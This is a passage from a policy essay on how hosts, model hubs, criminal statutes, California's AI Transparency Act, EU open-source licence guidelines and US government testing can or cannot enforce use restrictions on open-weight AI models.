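Hosts can also leave compliance to the customer. In *Applicable model developer licenses and terms*, Databricks lists several Llama models beside links to Meta's policies and tells customers that they are responsible for complying. Customers may at least see the policies there, but Databricks doesn't say on that page that it checks compliance. This is consistent with Klyman, who found little evidence that hosts enforce developers' policies. Databricks may still enforce its own terms.

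A host that runs the model and charges for each answer can monitor use more easily, because every prompt passes through its system. It is much harder to monitor a customer who rents a bare server and installs the model there. The cloud company can shut that server down, but it would probably learn of the misuse from someone else, such as a bank whose name appears in phishing emails.

A customer who loses access to one host can also try another. Several companies offer Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, for example. OpenRouter could close the customer's account and block access to all these hosts through its service, but the customer could still sign up with a host directly.

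### Kimi K3 and Muse Glimmer

Hosts have more power over models that few people can run themselves. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others are small enough to run on a personal device. Kimi K3 is an example of the first kind and Muse Glimmer of the second.

K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison. That is about 4.5 bits for each of its 2.8 trillion weights, so the files are already heavily compressed. Holding them in memory would take 65 consumer graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each. Willison expected that the earlier Kimi K2.5, which takes up 595 gigabytes, could run on two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, at about $10,000 apiece. Holding K3 would take four of these computers, which would cost about $40,000 in total.

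Renting K3 is far cheaper. Most of the hosts Willison counted charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At 300 tokens each, the two hundred phishing emails would cost about 90 cents to write, plus a little for the instructions and any reasoning the model did first. Almost anyone who wants to use K3 will therefore go through a host, and a host that checks its customers could prevent some misuse. But an army or a successful criminal gang could easily afford the $40,000 to use K3 without a host.

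At four bits each, Muse Glimmer's 30 billion weights take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single consumer graphics card. If a host bans someone who has such a card, that person can download the model and keep using it at home.

Glimmer can also write a good phishing email. Hosts therefore have the least leverage over fraud and harassment, which need only a small model, and the most over work that needs a very large one, such as a long, complicated cyberattack. That leverage will shrink as small models improve. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by UK AISI that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Models that fit on one card are further behind but also improving.

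### What a model hub can do

A hub such as Hugging Face can restrict who downloads a model, as Hugging Face did when Meta wanted to keep multimodal Llama out of the EU, but the restriction doesn't stop someone who finds an unrestricted copy.

The hub can also remove a model. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled access to GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive internet forum. People had already downloaded it more than 1,000 times, and the hub couldn't recover those copies. Removal did keep the model from people who heard about it later and didn't know where else to look.

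In 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image generators and add-ons for them, banned models made to imitate real people after pressure from its payment processors. Many of these models could be used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The news site 404 Media reported that users then moved more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The payment processors had no connection with the developers of the underlying models, but their pressure led Civitai to change its rules, which years of licence clauses apparently had not done.

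Some licences make it harder to keep a removed model offline. Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, and other users soon had copies online. The licence allows this as long as anyone who redistributes the model passes on the use restrictions.

Hubs also leave up many models that a developer might object to. People publish hundreds of models without refusals on Hugging Face each month, which suggests that it doesn't remove models for that alone. There are good arguments for that policy, since researchers study such models and a permissive licence allows them. A hub could more easily justify removing a model with hardly any lawful use, such as one trained to produce nude pictures of a particular actress.

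### Laws that apply whatever the licence says

Much of the worst misuse was already a crime before language models existed. Someone who sends phishing emails as part of a scheme to steal money commits wire fraud under US federal law, even if nobody falls for it, and faces up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors don't need to show which model wrote the emails. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers someone who uses a model to break into a bank's computers.

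Sexual images required a new law, the federal Take It Down Act, enacted in May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including realistic images made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, websites that carry users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it depicts. The victim doesn't have to find out who made the image or which generator they used.

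The criminal offence is publication, so someone who makes a fake nude picture of an adult colleague and shows it to nobody does not commit it, though state law may apply. If the picture shows a classmate under 18, laws on child sexual abuse material may apply even if its maker never shares it.

Federal law prohibits computer-generated sexual images of children that are indistinguishable from photographs of real ones. A separate obscenity statute also covers images of children who don't exist. Prosecutors used the second law in Wisconsin in 2024, when they charged a man with using Stable Diffusion to make thousands of obscene images of children and sending some to a 15-year-old boy. In February 2025 a district judge dismissed the charge of possessing the images at home, because the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material. The judge let the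 other charges proceed, and the government appealed the dismissal.

The Wisconsin case also shows how the police can learn about someone who runs a model privately. Neither Stability AI nor the police could see what the man was generating on his own computer, but Instagram reported his account after he allegedly used it to send images. Phishing emails and payments from victims also pass through monitored services. Someone who never shares what they generate, or shares it only over encrypted channels, is much harder to catch.

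Unlike Meta, police can also get a warrant to search a suspect's computer, where the model and its outputs may still be stored, and can ask foreign police for help. These powers are of little use if the suspect lives in a country that won't cooperate, as suspects in organised online fraud often do.

Criminal law does not cover everything that the licences prohibit. The electric company in Burlington may use an AI model to help run the grid if it follows the rules for electric utilities. An adult can write explicit fiction with Gemma 3, though Google's terms allow this only if it has artistic or similar value. The Chinese researchers who built a military chatbot on Llama had no reason to fear Chinese law. In these cases the licence may be the only rule against the use, and Apache 2.0 contains no such rule.

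### Should statutes replace private terms?

Henderson and Lemley think that legislatures, not AI companies, should decide which uses of AI to prohibit. They think courts have good reasons not to enforce many of the companies' terms, because those terms discourage honest research, limit competition and give companies something like copyright over things nobody should own. They concede that refusing to enforce the terms would leave developers with even fewer tools against misuse.

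The case for restricting use by law is strongest for serious harm to other people. A statute binds even a user who never saw Meta's licence, and a victim doesn't have to wait for Meta to act. A legislature can also include a defence for researchers, which Meta left out of its clause on safety measures.

The objections to relying on statutes are mostly practical. Contractor and colleagues turned to licences partly because legislators moved slowly, and the Take It Down Act did come almost three years after the release of Stable Diffusion. A developer can add a prohibition to its next licence in a day. A licence is also written to apply wherever someone uses the model, while statutes stop at borders. But these advantages matter little if the developer can't enforce the prohibition.

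A badly drafted statute can also do more damage than a licence. Someone who dislikes Meta's ban on use in critical infrastructure can choose Gemma 4, but nobody in the country can opt out of a criminal law. This is a reason to prohibit harmful conduct, such as fraud, and to be careful about prohibiting whole fields of use. Many licence clauses prohibit whole fields, so legislators shouldn't simply copy them.

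Under Henderson and Lemley's position, a developer could still keep a short list of prohibited uses to state what it considers acceptable, while the police and victims relied on statutes. But Henderson and Lemley worry that policymakers will rely on the private terms. They quote a 2024 report in which the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered letting a government agency review and approve model licences before developers released the weights. Such an agency could improve the wording, but it still couldn't detect a breach on a private computer.

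### California's duty to revoke a licence

California has gone further than reviewing licences by mandating some of their terms. The original text of the *California AI Transparency Act* requires providers to make licensees preserve the system's ability to add a hidden disclosure to its output. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

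The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time the system made the content, as far as technically feasible and reasonable. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* explains that the Act's definition of a generative AI system includes text generators, but its duties apply only to images, video and audio. The Act is therefore relevant to image generators such as Stable Diffusion but does not address phishing emails written with Llama.

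Legislators have changed the Act twice. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. On 30 September 2026, California enacted SB 1000, which took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the Act previously covered only systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. It now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California, which includes many small developers of open-weight image generators.

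SB 1000 also changed the duties concerning licensees. According to TechInformed, the version before the Assembly in August would have given developers 72 hours to cut off a licensee instead of 96. Developers need to check the enacted law before relying on the original 96 hours.

The Act removes several of the obstacles to enforcing a use restriction in court. Once the provider revokes the licence, the Act requires the licensee to stop using the model, whether or not anyone owns a copyright in the weights. State and local officials can ask a court to order the licensee to stop, without having to prove that the provider lost money. The provider also has a reason to act, because officials can seek a penalty from it of $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

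Violations are still hard to detect. The disclosure in many image generators is easy to disable because separate software adds it after the model produces the picture. If someone disables it at home, the provider can find only pictures without a disclosure, which could have come from any model. Someone like C, who got a copy from a third party and never accepted a licence, could also argue that they aren't a licensee.

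The Act is also hard to reconcile with permissive licences. Apache 2.0 doesn't require users to keep any disclosure feature, and its copyright permission is irrevocable, so a developer that released an image generator under Apache 2.0 alone would seem unable to meet the original duties. The developer could add a separate agreement about disclosures, but the model would then come with conditions that Apache users don't expect. Models that only write text don't have this problem.

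From 1 January 2027, under the 2025 amendment, a site that offers source code or weights for download may not "knowingly make available" a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. This rule may have more effect than the duty to revoke, because Hugging Face is much easier to find than the people who download from it. But a file of weights adds no disclosure by itself, so a site would have to decide whether to judge the weights alone or together with the software the developer recommends. A cautious site might remove models that are lawful to use elsewhere.

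The remedies address only part of the harm that legislators had in mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) mentions non-consensual deepfake pornography, scams and political disinformation. A disclosure can help a viewer recognise a fake, but the Act doesn't prohibit the fake. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that only public authorities can enforce the Act, so victims can't sue under it.

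### How the EU treats use restrictions

The EU's AI Act exempts developers from some paperwork if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use. They don't have to prepare the technical documentation that regulators can otherwise request, or the information pack for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which are generally the most capable ones, get no exemption.

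In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on which licences qualify. Users must be free to access, use, modify and distribute the model. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, sets a limit based on the number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for certain uses. But the Commission accepts narrow safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate.

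The Commission is thus more tolerant of use restrictions than the Open Source Initiative, whose definition requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. It is much less tolerant of commercial terms. The guidelines contain no rulings on particular licences, so the table gives only the likely result for four of them.

| Model | Would the licence probably qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer | Yes | Apache 2.0 allows any use |
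| Gemma 3 | Uncertain | Some prohibitions concern safety, but others, such as the limits on explicit content, are broader |
| Llama 4 | No | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission |
| Kimi K3 | No | Large hosting companies need a separate agreement |

A ban on developing biological weapons would easily meet the Commission's test. Meta's ban on passing off the model's output as human work probably would not, because it covers harmless uses, such as a student's birthday poem, as well as fraud. So a developer that wants both use restrictions and the exemption has a reason to ban only a few seriously dangerous uses.

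The incentive is modest because the exemption only saves paperwork. The Act doesn't require developers to restrict how people use open-weight models, and a developer that drops its restrictions loses nothing under this rule. A developer outside the exemption must include any acceptable use policy in its documentation, which shows regulators what the policy prohibits but not whether anyone obeys it.

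The guidelines also say that if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there can become responsible for the duties that would otherwise fall on the developer. Meta's clause on multimodal Llama probably doesn't exclude the market completely, because it bars European companies from using the weights themselves but lets Europeans use finished products that contain the model.

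### Does the US government test open-weight models?

Testing a model before release can help a developer decide whether to release the weights, but it can't restrict what users do with them afterwards. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary programme in which the government would examine advanced models before release, mainly for hacking ability. On 4 August the administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, two people told Reuters (*Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*, 2026).

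Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives more detail from people briefed on the meetings. The framework applied to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, though it didn't clearly define either. The government would have 30 days to review a model, during which the company would limit its own employees' access and log who used it. The framework also said nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release.

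This is hard to justify by the risks alone, since a developer can't correct or withdraw weights after publishing them. Governments and developers can still restrict a hosted model after its release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

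The administration may have had other reasons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told Axios that the administration seemed to fear "a closed AI oligopoly" more than competition from Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A review might also have put American open-weight developers at a disadvantage against Chinese ones, which wouldn't take part. But the programme was voluntary, so a developer that thought the delay would do it too much harm could have declined.

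The exclusion may not have lasted. The day after the meeting, Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal article *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told the companies they were considering adding open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models once they matched the most advanced models.

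Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it had done so, because the administration kept the framework secret. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the thresholds weren't public and that the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the programme covered. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House still hadn't published the framework as of 10 September. The August reports therefore support the claim that the government initially left out open-weight models, but not the claim that it still leaves them out.

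Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and even a wider programme would leave them out. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on companies that want the US government's goodwill.

Officials have considered other tools, most of which would work through hosts and other American businesses. In 2025 the administration discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breaches. The Commerce Department has also considered using its Entity List, which would cut off American access to a listed developer's models unless the government granted a licence.

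Liability would give hosts a much stronger reason to test models and check customers than a link to the developer's use policy does. Smaller hosts might also stop offering Chinese models, which would push some customers towards American models and others towards hosts abroad. This could considerably reduce access to K3, which few people can run themselves, but liability would do little to restrict the use of a small Qwen model already saved on someone's laptop.
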